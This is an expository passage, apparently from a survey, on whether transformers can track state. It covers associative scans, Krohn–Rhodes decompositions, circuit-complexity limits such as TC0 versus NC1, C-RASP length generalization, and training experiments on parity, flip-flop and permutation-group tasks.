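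Each round takes one layer. One attention head attends to the current position, another attends to the position at the right distance back, and the feedforward network composes the two functions. For an automaton with *s* states, the vector at each position holds 2*s* + 2 numbers (12 for five states), and the width of the feedforward network grows with *s*². The number of layers is the base-2 logarithm of the sequence length, rounded up, so 1,000 updates take 10 layers, 43,687 take 16 and a million take 20. The method relies only on associativity, so it works as well for S5 as for the light switch.

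### Memory cells, counters and simple groups

A transformer has to use an automaton's structure to simulate it with constant depth. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that every automaton breaks down into a cascade of simpler ones, in which each component reads the current input and the states of the components before it. The components are memory cells and simple groups, which are groups that do not break down further. Some simple groups are counters modulo a prime number. In all the others, the order of updates matters, and the smallest of these is A5.

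The theorem resembles factoring whole numbers into primes. Four people in four rooms have 24 possible arrangements, and the group of those arrangements breaks down into counters modulo 2, 3, 2 and 2. Five people in five rooms have 120 arrangements, and their group, S5, breaks down into a counter modulo 2 and the group A5. S5 is not solvable because A5 is not a counter and cannot be broken down further.

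Liu and colleagues illustrate a cascade with a car on a circular road. The car can advance by some number of places or reverse its direction. The order of inputs matters, since reversing and then advancing leads to a different place from advancing and then reversing. On a road with places 0 to 9, a car that starts at 0 might make this trip:

| Input | Reversals so far | Signed advance | Running sum | Place |
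|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance 4 | 0 | +4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reverse | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Advance 6 | 1 | −6 | −2 | 8 |
| Reverse | 2 | 0 | −2 | 8 |
| Advance 5 | 2 | +5 | 3 | 3 |

A transformer can compute each column for all rows at once from the columns to its left. The direction depends only on whether the number of reversals is odd or even, so the first component is a light switch that each reversal flips. Its state gives the sign of each advance, and the second component adds up the signed advances modulo 10. The general method for combining two groups this way takes four layers here, one for each component and two to translate between them.

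Each basic component needs only one layer. For a memory cell, an attention head has to find the latest write. Liu and colleagues give position *j* of *T* the score *j*/*T*, minus 1 if nothing is written there, so the latest write scores highest. But two neighbouring writes differ in score by only 1/*T*, and ordinary attention would spread its weight over both, so the construction multiplies the scores by *T* · ln(16*sT*), where *s* is the number of states. For a cell with two states, that factor is about 10,000 for 1,000 updates and 17 million for a million updates.

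For a counter, the head sums instead of selecting. Plain averaging would give the share of 1s among the symbols so far, and the same share means a different count at each position. An extra token at the start absorbs just enough attention for every position to receive the count divided by 2*T*. The feedforward network then converts the count into a remainder, which for the light switch is odd or even, by memorizing the remainder for every possible count. This requires a width of up to 8*T* for parity, or 8,000 units for 1,000 symbols. With a million symbols, the network must distinguish values that differ by one part in two million, which takes about 21 bits. Units with a periodic response, such as a sine function, would remove the need for a wider network on longer inputs.

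Joining such components proves Liu and colleagues' Theorem 2: a transformer can simulate any solvable automaton with *s* states at a depth of order *s*² log *s*, whatever the input length *T*. The general bound on the width has one term proportional to *T* and another in which *s* is raised to a power that grows like 2^*s*. Leaving out constant factors, five states give a depth of about 60 and a width of 5^32, or about 2 × 10^22.

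These are worst-case bounds, and simple automata such as the car need far less. But a constant depth can still be large. For ten states, the same formula gives more than 300 layers, while the scan handles a million updates in 20 layers. At the sequence lengths that language models process in practice, the logarithmic solution can be shallower than the constant-depth one, and it also works for automata that aren't solvable.

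Some automata also have much shallower solutions than the general recipe gives. Liu and colleagues' main example is a gridworld in which a walker steps left or right along a line of *n* cells with a wall at each end. The walker's position would be a running sum of its steps if the walls didn't block some of them, and finding out which steps are blocked seems to require following the whole walk. This automaton is known as an extreme case for Krohn–Rhodes decompositions, but Theorem 3 shows that a transformer of depth two can simulate it for any *n* and *T*.

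The walker's final position follows from the last time it was at a wall, because no step after that is blocked. Running sums that ignore the walls are enough to find that time. For example, a walker on cells numbered 0 to 3 starts in cell 0 and moves right, right, right, right, left, left, right. The running sums are 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 3. Going back from the end, the sums first span a range of three, the full length of the line, when we reach the sum after the first move. The sum rises from 1 at that point to 4 after the fourth move. A rise equal to the length of the line must bring the walker to the right-hand wall, wherever it was before, so it is in cell 3 after the fourth move. The sum then falls by one overall, so the walker ends in cell 2.

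The depth-two result assumes that the network can take the maximum of many numbers in a single step. Without that operation, the feedforward part needs either depth that grows with log *n* or width that grows exponentially with *n*.

### One model for every length

All of these constructions start from a given length *T* and then choose weights for a transformer that works at that length. The claim that one set of weights works at every length is stronger, and whether training would find such weights is a separate question. A claim that transformers "can" track some kind of state may mean any of these three things.

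Liu and colleagues prove only the weakest of the three. In their scan, the weights that select a position some distance back depend on *T*, and their constructions for memory cells and counters need larger weights or wider networks as *T* grows. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, add that the scan uses unusual position encodings and removes residual connections, which normally add each layer's output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. They consider it unclear whether a standard transformer could implement the scan.

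Merrill and Sabharwal's own constructions keep the residual connections and use one set of weights, but they assume averaging hard attention, an idealization in which a head gives equal weight to all positions tied for the highest score and none to the others. Even a tiny difference between two scores is enough for the head to exclude the lower-scoring position, so a memory cell no longer needs weights that grow with the input.

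They also found a way to compute remainders without a wider network. Suppose the input has 17 ones by position 40, and the model needs the remainder when 17 is divided by 5. Position 40 attends to position 17, where the remainder is already available. The model computes it there by finding the latest multiple of 5, which is 15, and its quotient, 3. Positions 15, 16 and 17 all have this quotient, and subtracting one from their count gives the remainder, 2. The procedure takes seven layers. The positions act as the lookup table, so the table grows with the input while the weights stay the same.

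With this tool, Merrill and Sabharwal build a looped transformer, which repeats the same layers, to recognize any given regular language. It repeats a block of eight layers once per round of the scan, then applies nine final layers. A thousand updates take ten repetitions and a total depth of 89, and a million take a depth of 169. A repeated layer adds its new results to a vector that still contains its old ones, so the construction has to erase intermediate values after use.

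If each layer can have its own weights, those weights can encode the number of the current round, and the required depth falls to four layers per round plus five. Processing 1,000 updates then takes 45 layers, 43,687 updates take 69, and a million take 85. A model with 32 layers can complete six rounds, enough for 64 updates, and one with 80 layers can handle 262,144 updates. Merrill and Sabharwal's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 updates for these two depths, but by their formula each would take one more layer.

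The figures depend heavily on what counts as a layer. Under Liu and colleagues' assumptions, 32 layers would be enough for about four billion updates rather than 64 updates. Both numbers come from particular constructions, so neither is a limit on what 32 layers can do. The logarithmic relationship does seem to hold in training. When Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers on A5, each doubling of the sequence length required about 4.8 more layers.

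Logarithmic depth also helps with problems that no finite automaton can solve, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network of *n* points. Each round doubles the length of the paths the model can detect. For example, two points are linked by a path of at most eight steps if some third point lies within four steps of both. Merrill and Sabharwal's looped model uses two layers per round, but it also needs *n*³ blank tokens as working space, or a million tokens for 100 points. Under another standard conjecture, a transformer of logarithmic depth still cannot compute the output of an arbitrary circuit described in its input.

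### Four levels of state tracking

The kinds of program statement that *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* ties to the circuit classes form four levels of state tracking, each of which contains the one before. The levels differ in the Krohn–Rhodes components that they need:

- Write once needs only latches, which can change once and never change back. Mathematicians call such problems r-trivial.
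- Overwrite needs memory cells, and its problems are the aperiodic ones.
- Self-increment, which changes a value using the old value, adds counters modulo a prime and covers all solvable problems.
- Swap can require any simple group if there are enough variables, so this level covers all finite state tracking.

The program statements are only a guide. An automaton is aperiodic if repeating any sequence of inputs eventually stops making a difference. "Add 1 to x, but stop at 10" passes this test because x stays at 10 after ten repetitions, while "Add 1 to x and go back to 0 after 9" fails because x keeps cycling. Both statements use the old value of x, but the first belongs with the overwrites, as does the gridworld, where enough steps to the left always end at the left-hand wall.

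A transformer's place in this hierarchy depends on its numerical precision and its type of attention. Softmax attention, the standard kind, gives every position some weight.

| Attention | Precision | State tracking that it can do at every length |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Fixed number of bits | Write once |
| Softmax | Fixed, except inside the sums that attention computes | All of write once and part of overwrite |
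| Softmax | Logarithmic | At most self-increment, if TC0 and NC1 differ; exact reach unknown |
| Averaging hard | Logarithmic | Exactly self-increment, if TC0 and NC1 differ |

The last row is a new result of the paper. Its proof implements a memory cell in one layer and a counter in eight, using Merrill and Sabharwal's method for remainders, and then stacks these parts following the Krohn–Rhodes theorem. The result improves on Liu and colleagues' Theorem 2 because one model works at every length. The first row depends on how the model does arithmetic. A fixed-precision softmax transformer that adds floating-point numbers strictly from left to right can also do some overwriting, but nothing beyond that level. None of the transformers in the table reaches the swap level, though one version of Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design, does.

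The third row, which is closest to the setting of the impossibility theorem, is unresolved. Averaging hard attention can separate two scores however close they are, but softmax attention with one set of weights cannot stay focused on a single position as the number of competing positions grows, unless the gaps between scores also grow. Nobody has shown whether log-precision softmax transformers can overcome this limitation for every solvable automaton.

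### What carries over to longer inputs

The second row of the table matters most for training because it corresponds to C-RASP, a small programming language. Researchers use C-RASP to model what transformers learn in a way that generalizes to longer inputs. For each position in a string, a C-RASP program can count how many positions up to and including that one have some yes/no property, compare such counts, and use the result as a new property. An earlier paper, *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that an idealized form of training generalizes to longer inputs on every problem that C-RASP can express.

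A shallow transformer can check that the letters a and b alternate, starting with a. Each position counts the a's and b's so far and checks that there are either as many a's as b's or one more a. The last position then counts how many positions failed the check. Neither count has an upper limit, so the same program works for strings of any length.

This method fails for a memory cell, although Liu and colleagues' construction simulates one with a single layer. To read the cell, the last position has to find the latest write. An earlier position cannot determine whether it holds the latest write, because it has no access to later positions. The last position can count the writes, but the count does not identify which write is the latest, and C-RASP cannot compare counts at different positions. C-RASP also cannot simulate the light switch, because it can count the flips but cannot determine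 whether the count is odd or even.

Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, worked out exactly which regular languages C-RASP can express. These include all write-once problems and some but not all of the aperiodic ones. They could not use the standard Krohn–Rhodes theory because C-RASP lacks its basic components, memory cells and simple groups, so they replaced these with unlimited counting on the whole numbers. The regular languages C-RASP can express are those that can be built from checks of matching brackets with a fixed limit on nesting. The simplest case is the alternating string. They also give a procedure that decides whether C-RASP can express a given regular language, in time polynomial in the number of distinct combined updates.

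Any automaton that contains a memory cell is excluded, and the cell can be hard to spot. Yang and colleagues compare strings made of the blocks ab and bbaa with strings made of the blocks ab and aabb. The two sets look almost the same, but transformers trained on strings of up to 50 letters generalized very differently on them.

The second language contains a memory cell with two states. In one, the string read so far has just started a block with a single a. In the other, it is one b short of completing aabb. From either state, reading ba leads to the first state and reading baab leads to the second, so each sequence overwrites the previous state. In the first language, no letter takes two different states of a valid string to the same state, so nothing can be overwritten.

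The gridworld contains a memory cell for a similar reason, since *n* steps to the left put the walker at one wall and *n* steps to the right put it at the other, wherever it started. If stepping off either end broke the rules instead, the task would be a matter of checking counts, and C-RASP could express it. A solution of depth two therefore exists for a task on which C-RASP gives no reason to expect generalization. The same mismatch appears with other simple automata:

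| Automaton | Depth that is enough for one given length | One model for every length | In C-RASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating letters | Constant | Yes | Yes |
| Memory cell | 1 layer | Yes, with averaging hard attention | No |
| Light switch | 1 layer, wider for longer inputs | Yes, with averaging hard attention | No |
| Gridworld | 2 layers | Yes, with averaging hard attention | No |
| S5 | Logarithmic | Only with more repetitions for longer inputs, if TC0 and NC1 differ | No |

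Yang and colleagues tested the prediction on 125 regular languages, with models trained on strings of up to 50 letters. On languages in C-RASP, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 500 letters. On the others, it fell quickly, usually soon after strings exceeded 50 letters. The evidence is broad, but the test favours the theory in some respects. The models had no position encodings, which most language models have, and the main results show the best successful run for each language. The proof covers only success inside C-RASP, so failure outside it is an observed pattern. Ordinary training does not guarantee success inside C-RASP either. Transformers trained on the benchmark that accompanies the four-level hierarchy lost accuracy on longer inputs even for write-once problems, all of which C-RASP can express.

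## Which internal solutions the bounds leave possible

The limit on transformers doesn't by itself show that a language model relies on tricks when it seems to follow a long chain of events. Under the theorem, no model of fixed depth can track every automaton over inputs of every length, but at any particular length several different internal solutions could give the same right answers. These solutions differ in how many layers and how much width they need, and in which inputs they fail on.

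### Five candidates

Suppose a model has to give the arrangement of the five people after *T* swaps, without writing anything first. The most direct solution simulates the swaps one at a time, going up the layers. In the version Li and colleagues describe, each position keeps its own swap until the layer below has produced the arrangement at the previous position, and then combines the two. The arrangement after the first swap appears in layer 1, the arrangement after the second in layer 2, and so on. This needs very little width, because the arrangement fits in seven bits, but it needs *T* layers, so a model with *L* layers is right only up to about *L* swaps.

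A model can use fewer layers if it uses lookup tables. If each layer handles a chunk of *k* swaps, as in the block-by-block solution that Liu and colleagues mention, it needs a table with 10^*k* rows. A model with 50 layers could track 150 swaps with a thousand rows per layer, and 300 swaps with a million. To track 1,000 swaps, it would need chunks of 20, and so 10^20 rows per layer. The model would also have to learn the rows in training, so it could fail on a short input containing an unfamiliar chunk.

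With an associative scan, when the rounds run out, the last position holds the combined effect of the most recent updates but not the arrangement they acted on. Six rounds cover the last 64 swaps, so from swap 65 on, the arrangement at the start of that window is missing. A seventh round extends the window to 128 swaps.

The depth of a parallel solution for a solvable automaton doesn't limit how long a string it can handle, but Liu and colleagues point out that such a solution can fail on unfamiliar counts. For the light switch, the network must have memorized whether each possible number of flips is odd or even. A model trained on random strings of 100 symbols sees about fifty 1s in a typical string and almost never more than seventy. It could therefore fail on a string of the same length with ninety 1s. A step-by-step solution wouldn't have this weakness, because it stores only "on" or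 "off".

The last candidate is a collection of heuristics. One rule might be that if no event has named Ann, she is still in room 1. The rule is always right when it applies, and a shallow model can check whether it applies in a story of any length. But four of the ten possible swaps involve Ann, so with random swaps the rule covers 60% of cases after one event, 13% after four and 0.6% after ten. Other rules could cover some of the remaining cases. In a story where most people appear in only a few events, a modest number of such rules might cover many cases.

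| Solution | Layers for *T* updates | Width | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | *T* | Constant | After about *L* updates in a model with *L* layers |
| Tables for chunks of *k* swaps | *T*/*k* | 10^*k* | After about *kL* swaps, or on unfamiliar chunks |
| Associative scan | Proportional to log *T* | Depends on the number of states | After 2^*R* updates in a model with room for *R* rounds |
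| Parallel, constant depth | Constant | Can grow with *T* | On unfamiliar counts; impossible at every length for S5 if TC0 and NC1 differ |
| Heuristics | Constant | Grows with the number of rules | Wherever no rule fits, at any length |

The candidates also produce different patterns in a model's internal activations. Researchers can look for these with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a quantity from the activations. Li and colleagues predict where a probe for the current state should succeed in each layer. On a sequence of 64 updates, a probe at layer 4 should succeed at 4 positions if the model works step by step, and at 16 if it uses a scan with one round per layer. If the model uses a parallel solution, the probe should succeed at every position once the layer is deep enough.

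Real models may combine candidate solutions. Li and colleagues describe a mixed procedure that first finds whether the final arrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, which a shallow network can do, and then uses a scan to choose among the remaining arrangements. They report finding the scan and this mixture in trained models, but neither pure step-by-step simulation nor a fully parallel solution.

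Some writers on AI call language models "simulators". The label describes a model's outputs and is compatible with every row of the table. A model could continue a story as if it were following a world while internally matching the text against a huge store of shallow patterns, each of which slightly changes the prediction of the next word. It need not contain anything like the program a person would write to simulate the same events. The opposite mistake is also possible. A model that contains an exact procedure with six rounds could handle 64 swaps and suddenly fail at 65, which may make it look as if it relied on shallow patterns.

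### A state that climbs the layers

In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu of Google DeepMind (2026) argue that if a model tracks state step by step, computing each new state from the previous state and the next input, the new state has to sit in a higher layer than the old one. This is because information in a transformer never flows to a lower layer during a pass. The state therefore moves up with every update until it reaches the top layer. Running the same layers several times gives the state more room to move up but doesn't stop this. They conclude that language models need some form of recurrence from one token to the next.

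Mozer and colleagues also describe a problem that appears long before the model runs out of layers. In their example, Fred takes a day off work, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash first gave advice about footwear for a river bank, and then answered that Fred would very likely find a cash machine there. Mozer and colleagues explain the reversal with work by Lepori and colleagues (2025) on a smaller model, Gemma2-9B. In that model's shallow layers, the vector for an ambiguous word like "bank" mixes both meanings, and the river meaning is singled out only in the deeper layers. The shallow layers at later words cannot use that result, but they can use the ordinary association between banks and cash machines, which may determine the answer before the right meaning becomes available.

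A conclusion that a model reaches in layer 6 can support further inferences only from layer 7 on. If every link in a chain of inferences took six layers, a model with 48 layers could make only eight links. Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that newer and more powerful models are much less prone to the error about the bank, but they still regard it as a sign of a basic limitation of the architecture.

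Their other main example doesn't fit the explanation as well. Gemini 3, in its Fast version, had to think of a number between 1 and 100 and respond to guesses. It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, which no number satisfies. Staying consistent in this game takes very little depth. The model only has to find the lowest guess it answered with "lower" and the highest it answered with "higher", and three guesses are too few to use up the layers of a large model. In another game, a version that writes out its reasoning chose 42 and recorded the choice in its own text, where it could look it up, but still answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. Both are failures to track state, but running out of layers doesn't explain them.

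The argument about climbing applies to any solution that computes each state from the one before. It doesn't apply to a scan, which computes the states after events 7 and 8 in the same round, without using either to compute the other. Mozer and colleagues concede that logarithmic depth is enough for every regular language. They also cite a proof by Fagnou and colleagues (2024) that one task of tracking entities through *n* changes requires log *n* + 1 layers. They reply that the positive results concern whether someone can construct such a solution, not whether a model can learn it. This is fair, but it replaces an argument about the network's shape with a question about training.

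### From the theorem to a mechanism

The step from the theorem to a claim about mechanisms is easier to judge when each premise stands separately:

1. In one pass, a transformer with fixed depth, log precision and polynomial width can compute only what TC0 circuits can compute.
2. A model that tracked every automaton exactly at every length would solve the S5 word problem, which is complete for NC1.
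3. TC0 and NC1 differ.
4. Therefore no such transformer tracks every automaton exactly at every length in one pass.
5. Some language models nevertheless give right answers after long sequences of updates.
6. Therefore, in each such case, the task is easier than S5, or the length has a limit, or the model's method is wrong on some inputs, or the model wrote out intermediate text.

The first two premises are theorems, the third is the conjecture and the fifth is an observation. The conclusion follows from them, but it is weaker than it seems. Every test uses inputs of limited length, which makes one of the four alternatives in the last line true in every observable case, so the argument never establishes any of the other three. Concluding that a model relies on heuristics requires a further premise, that the inputs were too long for an exact solution to fit into that particular model.

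A defender of exact world models can point out that real contexts are finite. At any single input length, a large enough circuit can store every answer in a lookup table, so the theorem cannot show that a given model fails anywhere inside its context window. For the same reason, He et al. have to fix a circuit's depth and the exponent in its size limit before they define the best accuracy that a shallow circuit can reach on a task. But the lookup table is no reason to expect success, because no real model has room for it except at very short lengths. Whether an exact solution is plausible at a given length depends on which of the five candidates fits into the model's layers and width.

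Even if every token in Lee's longest documents were an update, 18 rounds of the scan would be enough to process them. That means 18 layers under Liu and colleagues' assumptions and 77 by Merrill and Sabharwal's more conservative count. Depth alone therefore doesn't rule out an exact solution for most of the sequences people test language models on.

This calculation leaves out the layers a language model needs to turn sentences into updates before the scan and to turn the result into an answer afterwards. The river bank example suggests that turning sentences into updates can itself take several layers.

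Width is a more serious problem in richer worlds. A world with ten yes/no variables has 1,024 states. A step-by-step solution only has to carry ten bits from layer to layer, but a scan has to carry functions from states to states. For this world, Liu and colleagues' general construction uses 2,050 numbers at each position and a feedforward network with a width on the order of a million. With twenty variables, there are about a million states, and each position needs about two million numbers. This problem doesn't arise with the five rooms because the combined effect of any number of swaps can be described by a short list of who replaces whom. Updates that overwrite variables with constants also combine into a short description. Where updates interact in arbitrary ways, a scan may need few layers but still be too wide to be practical.

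A model also has to learn the updates. Liu and colleagues count the automata that a learner would have to tell apart. With five states and ten input symbols, there are already 5^50, or about 9 × 10^34. They conclude that a model can't identify large automata efficiently from data unless its training favours some automata over others. Natural text presumably helps, since it repeatedly describes the same few kinds of change, but this doesn't follow from the circuit bounds.

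### Random inputs and ordinary ones

The impossibility theorem concerns only the worst case, so it doesn't determine how often a heuristic can be right. He and colleagues define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that shallow circuits can reach on inputs from a given distribution. The ceiling can be close to 1 even for a task that no shallow circuit solves on every input, or as low as random guessing.

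For A5, with each update drawn evenly from its 60 permutations, the ceiling is 1/60, the same as guessing. This result relies only on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. It goes back to *Shielding circuits with groups* (2014), in which Miles and Viola sought to protect cryptographic hardware from attackers who can observe simple functions of its internal signals. They proved that, if the two classes differ, then for infinitely many sequence lengths the output of a TC0 circuit has almost the same distribution whatever the product of the permutations is.

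Asking an easier question about the same sequence, such as who is in room 1, therefore doesn't help. If a shallow circuit's output hardly depends on the final arrangement, the circuit would get that answer right about one time in five.

The proof turns a heuristic that works on random inputs into an exact method for all inputs, which can't exist if the conjecture is true. The main tool is a way to disguise any sequence as a random one. To find the product of *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*₃, choose random permutations *r*₁ and *r*₂ and give the heuristic this sequence instead:

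*g*₁*r*₁, *r*₁⁻¹*g*₂*r*₂, *r*₂⁻¹*g*₃

Each random permutation cancels with its inverse in the next term, so the sequence is random except that its product stays the same. He and colleagues also put random permutations at the two ends, which scrambles the product. Undoing these permutations on the heuristic's answer gives an estimate of the original product. After this treatment the hardest sequence looks like any other, so a heuristic that does well on typical inputs must do equally well on it.

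Suppose the heuristic is right only slightly more often than 1 time in 60. A circuit can run it on many disguised copies in parallel, adding only constant depth, and count the estimates with majority gates. The most frequent estimate can still be wrong, because the heuristic might make one particular error more often than others. He and colleagues therefore store a profile of how often each kind of error occurs and look for the answer that makes the observed frequencies fit it. If a wrong answer fitted as well, the profile would look nearly the same after shifting it by some permutation other than the identity. Because A5 is a simple group, the same would then hold for every shift, so the profile would be almost flat. That contradicts the assumption that the heuristic beats guessing, so only the right answer fits. The circuit can therefore turn a slight advantage on random inputs into an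 exact solution for every input.

Other groups leave room for partial solutions. In S5, a permutation is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps, and the product of a sequence is odd if the sequence contains an odd number of odd permutations. A circuit that counts them can rule out half of the 120 possible answers. He and colleagues work out how far such counting goes in each of the groups that Merrill and colleagues used, and in S5:

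| Updates drawn evenly from | Guessing | Counting, then guessing | Ceiling for shallow circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 60 | 1/60 | 1 | 1 |
| Even rearrangements of four objects, with a counter modulo 5 | 1/60 | 1/4 | 1 |
| S5 | 1/120 | 1/60 | 1/60, if TC0 and NC1 differ |
| A5 | 1/60 | 1/60 | 1/60, if TC0 and NC1 differ |

These ceilings are also asymptotic. Miles and Viola's theorem covers infinitely many sequence lengths but possibly not all of them, and He and colleagues assume a slightly stronger form of the conjecture to cover every sufficiently large length. Miles and Viola also prove a result that needs no conjecture, but it covers only constant-depth circuits in which the number of majority gates is on the order of the square of the logarithm of the sequence length. That result doesn't apply to transformers, because they do something like counting at every position.

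Even so, random A5 sequences are a useful test of how a model tracks state. If a model answers long sequences correctly far more often than the chance rate of 1 in 60, without writing intermediate steps, it is probably composing the updates in some form, because shallow rules are unlikely to explain that accuracy. Good performance on chess games or ordinary stories is much weaker evidence of composition, because shallow rules may be enough for the distribution those inputs come from.

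He et al. give an extreme example with A5. Suppose that in nearly all inputs, at most three updates change the state. A shallow circuit can mark those updates, number them by counting, then retrieve and compose them. Its accuracy approaches 1 as the inputs get longer, although the worst case is as hard as before. Tracking who has the treasure in a long novel where it changes hands three times is a problem of this kind.

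Frequent reminders of the state have a similar effect. Suppose the five people trade rooms at random, but on average one event in twenty sends everyone back to their original room. However long the story is, a model that can compose only the last 64 events will find a reset among them 96% of the time and can then give the exact arrangement. One more round of the scan extends the window to 128 events and raises that figure to 99.9%. The model simulates the events within its window exactly, but its method is a heuristic for the whole story because it fails whenever the last reset is too far back. In a test that used only stories of this kind, the method would be hard to distinguish from an exact simulation of the whole story.

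## Small transformers trained to simulate automata

When researchers train a small transformer from scratch on a known automaton, the model's accuracy is much easier to interpret. They choose the updates, their frequencies and the sequence lengths, so they can rule out resets and other features that turn a long problem into a short one. These experiments show which solutions training finds under known conditions, but not what a language model learns from text. Text mixes many kinds of update and rarely gives the state after each one, and a language model uses the same weights to learn everything else at the same time.

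### Accurate at one length, unreliable beyond it

Liu and colleagues ran the first broad study of this kind alongside their proofs. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to simulate 19 automata, ranging from parity and gridworlds to A5 and S5, on random sequences of 100 updates. The models had to output the state after every update, and the training data included all 100 correct states. Each model was trained on at most about a million sequences. Memorizing whole sequences could not work, because even parity, with only two input symbols, has 2^100 (about 10^30) possible inputs of this length.

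For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs gave more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. The more complex automata, in which the order of updates matters, needed deeper networks. A 16-layer model cannot carry out 100 updates at one per layer, so the successful models must have handled several per layer. A scan would take seven rounds for 100 updates, which fits easily within 16 layers.

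Liu and colleagues asked whether training can find a shortcut, so reporting the best of 20 runs was reasonable. But the best run does not show how unstable the training was. Runs that differed only in their random starting weights ended at very different accuracies, and some models got worse as training went on. An accuracy of 99% also does not establish that a model simulates the automaton exactly, because a test can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

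Liu and colleagues then made the training data less informative. In one experiment, the labels included only part of each state, such as which object was in first place in S5 or whether a counter modulo 4 was at zero. Accuracy stayed at 99.6% or higher. In another, they labeled the S5 state only at random positions. As the labels became sparser, the transformers often failed to find a good solution, while an LSTM, a recurrent network with a gated memory, remained accurate. Removing labels doesn't change what a network can express, so the transformers' failure was one of learning.

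The parity models also showed the weakness on unfamiliar counts. They lost accuracy when the share of 1s in the test strings moved away from one half, even though the strings did not get longer. Liu and colleagues suggest memorized counts as a possible explanation, based on the error pattern rather than a full analysis of the weights.

Accuracy dropped sharply for both parity and bracket matching on sequences longer than those in training, partly because the models had never seen the later position encodings. Shifting the positions at random during training or leaving out the encodings helped, but neither made the models fully reliable. Liu and colleagues got perfect accuracy only by training the transformer to write out each state and biasing its attention towards recent tokens, which makes it work like a recurrent network.

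### Errors in a one-bit memory

A memory cell is simpler than parity, because only the latest write matters. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu et al., 2023) tested whether transformers learn to simulate one reliably. Each sequence has 256 instructions ("write", "read" or "ignore"), each followed by a bit. The bit after "read" must match the bit after the most recent "write". If a sequence goes "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 1, read", the next bit must be 0.

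In the training data, 80% of the instructions were "ignore", with the rest split evenly between "write" and "read". On new sequences with the same mix, transformers could seem to have learned the task perfectly. Liu and colleagues then tested them on two other mixes. When 98% of the instructions were "ignore", the latest write was often a hundred or more instructions back. When only 10% were "ignore", there were many earlier writes that could draw attention away from the latest one. The transformers made occasional errors on both mixes, and the error rate varied between runs and even during a single run. A one-layer LSTM, trained on a twentieth as many sequences, made no errors in any of 100 runs.

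Attending only to recent tokens doesn't explain these results. A model with that limit would have to guess after a long gap, where the transformers were usually right, and would have no trouble when writes were frequent, where the transformers sometimes failed. Liu and colleagues suggest two other causes. Softmax attention can become less concentrated on a single position as sequences grow. They also prove, in a simplified one-layer model, that even attention that picks a single position can pick the wrong write unless the weights satisfy an exact condition.

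They trained 10,625 transformers, varying their size, the amount of data, the position encodings and many other settings. Larger models and more data of the same kind gave modest improvements. Penalizing spread-out attention reduced errors by about a factor of ten, but it also led some models to attend to an early write instead of the latest one. Adding the rare mixes to the training data worked best by far, though only 6 of 25 runs showed no errors. It also makes the test sequences familiar, so it doesn't solve the problem of generalizing to unfamiliar ones.

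Rare errors matter because larger automata are built from such cells, and one wrong bit can corrupt everything that depends on it. Liu and colleagues suspect that similar errors cause some of the false statements language models make about a text they have just been given. They say their experiments cannot confirm this hypothesis.

### How much data each length needs

Failures on unfamiliar lengths would matter less if training could cover every length a model will meet. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how much data that takes. Their main task was addition modulo a number between 2 and 100 (modulo 2 is parity). For each setting, they searched for the smallest training set, up to about 16 million sequences, from which at least one of 15 runs learned the task. The search took more than 200,000 training runs.

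They compared a six-layer transformer with an LSTM and a linear recurrent model, each with a single recurrent layer. They also varied what the training data revealed. It could give only the final state, give the state next to each input symbol, or list all the states after the whole input, as in a chain of thought. For parity on a mixture of all lengths from 2 up to a maximum, the transformer and the LSTM needed this many sequences:

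| Model | What the training data gives | Up to length 5 | Up to length 10 | Up to length 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Final state only | 37 | 549 | Not learned |
| Transformer | State next to each symbol | 27 | 313 | 2,000 |
| Transformer | All states after the input | 36 | 198 | 744 |
| LSTM | Final state only | 16 | 21 | 64 |
| LSTM | State next to each symbol | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The transformer did not learn parity from final states alone, even when the training set contained nearly all of the roughly two million strings of up to 20 bits. With a state next to each symbol, the LSTM could learn parity from as few as two strings, because longer strings contain more labelled updates and the LSTM applies the same rule to each. The gap between the two models widened with more states. For addition modulo 5 up to length 20, with a state next to each symbol, the transformer needed about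 two million sequences and the LSTM needed 80.

Ebrahimi and colleagues then asked whether learning one length helps with the others. If *N*_n is the number of sequences needed to learn length *n* alone, and *N*_joint is the number needed to learn all lengths from 2 to *L* together, their sharing factor is

κ = (*N*_2 + *N*_3 + … + *N*_L) / *N*_joint

A value well above 1 means that examples of one length help a model learn other lengths. For addition modulo 5 up to length 10, both recurrent models had values far above 1, except when the states came after the input. The transformer's value was about 1 or lower with every kind of data. It was lowest, at 0.28, when the states came after the input, which means that one transformer for all nine lengths needed more than three times as many sequences as nine separate transformers did in total. Even so, transformers learned most easily from this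 kind of data. The pattern was the same for S5. On sequences twice as long as any in training, the transformers stayed close to chance in every setting.

Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that transformers learn a largely separate solution for each length. The sharing factor is indirect evidence for this, since it compares amounts of data and doesn't examine the weights. When the states come after the input, 30 sequences are enough for length 10 alone, but lengths 2 to 10 together take 1,100. The next number to add is always the same distance back when the length is fixed, but that distance varies when lengths are mixed. The transformer may therefore not share the lookup between lengths, even if it shares the addition.

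The idea that a model learns a separate solution for each length also fits poorly with results on data that gives the state next to each symbol. For addition modulo 5, a transformer learned length 20 alone from 9,200 sequences and a mixture of lengths from two million. A model that reads from left to right computes its tenth answer in the same way whatever comes later, so one that has learned length 20 has already learned every shorter length. Only one in 19 sequences in the mixture reaches position 20, which could explain a factor of 19 but not the actual factor of about 200. Mixing the lengths seems to make training itself harder, for reasons the study doesn't identify.

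### Removing the written steps

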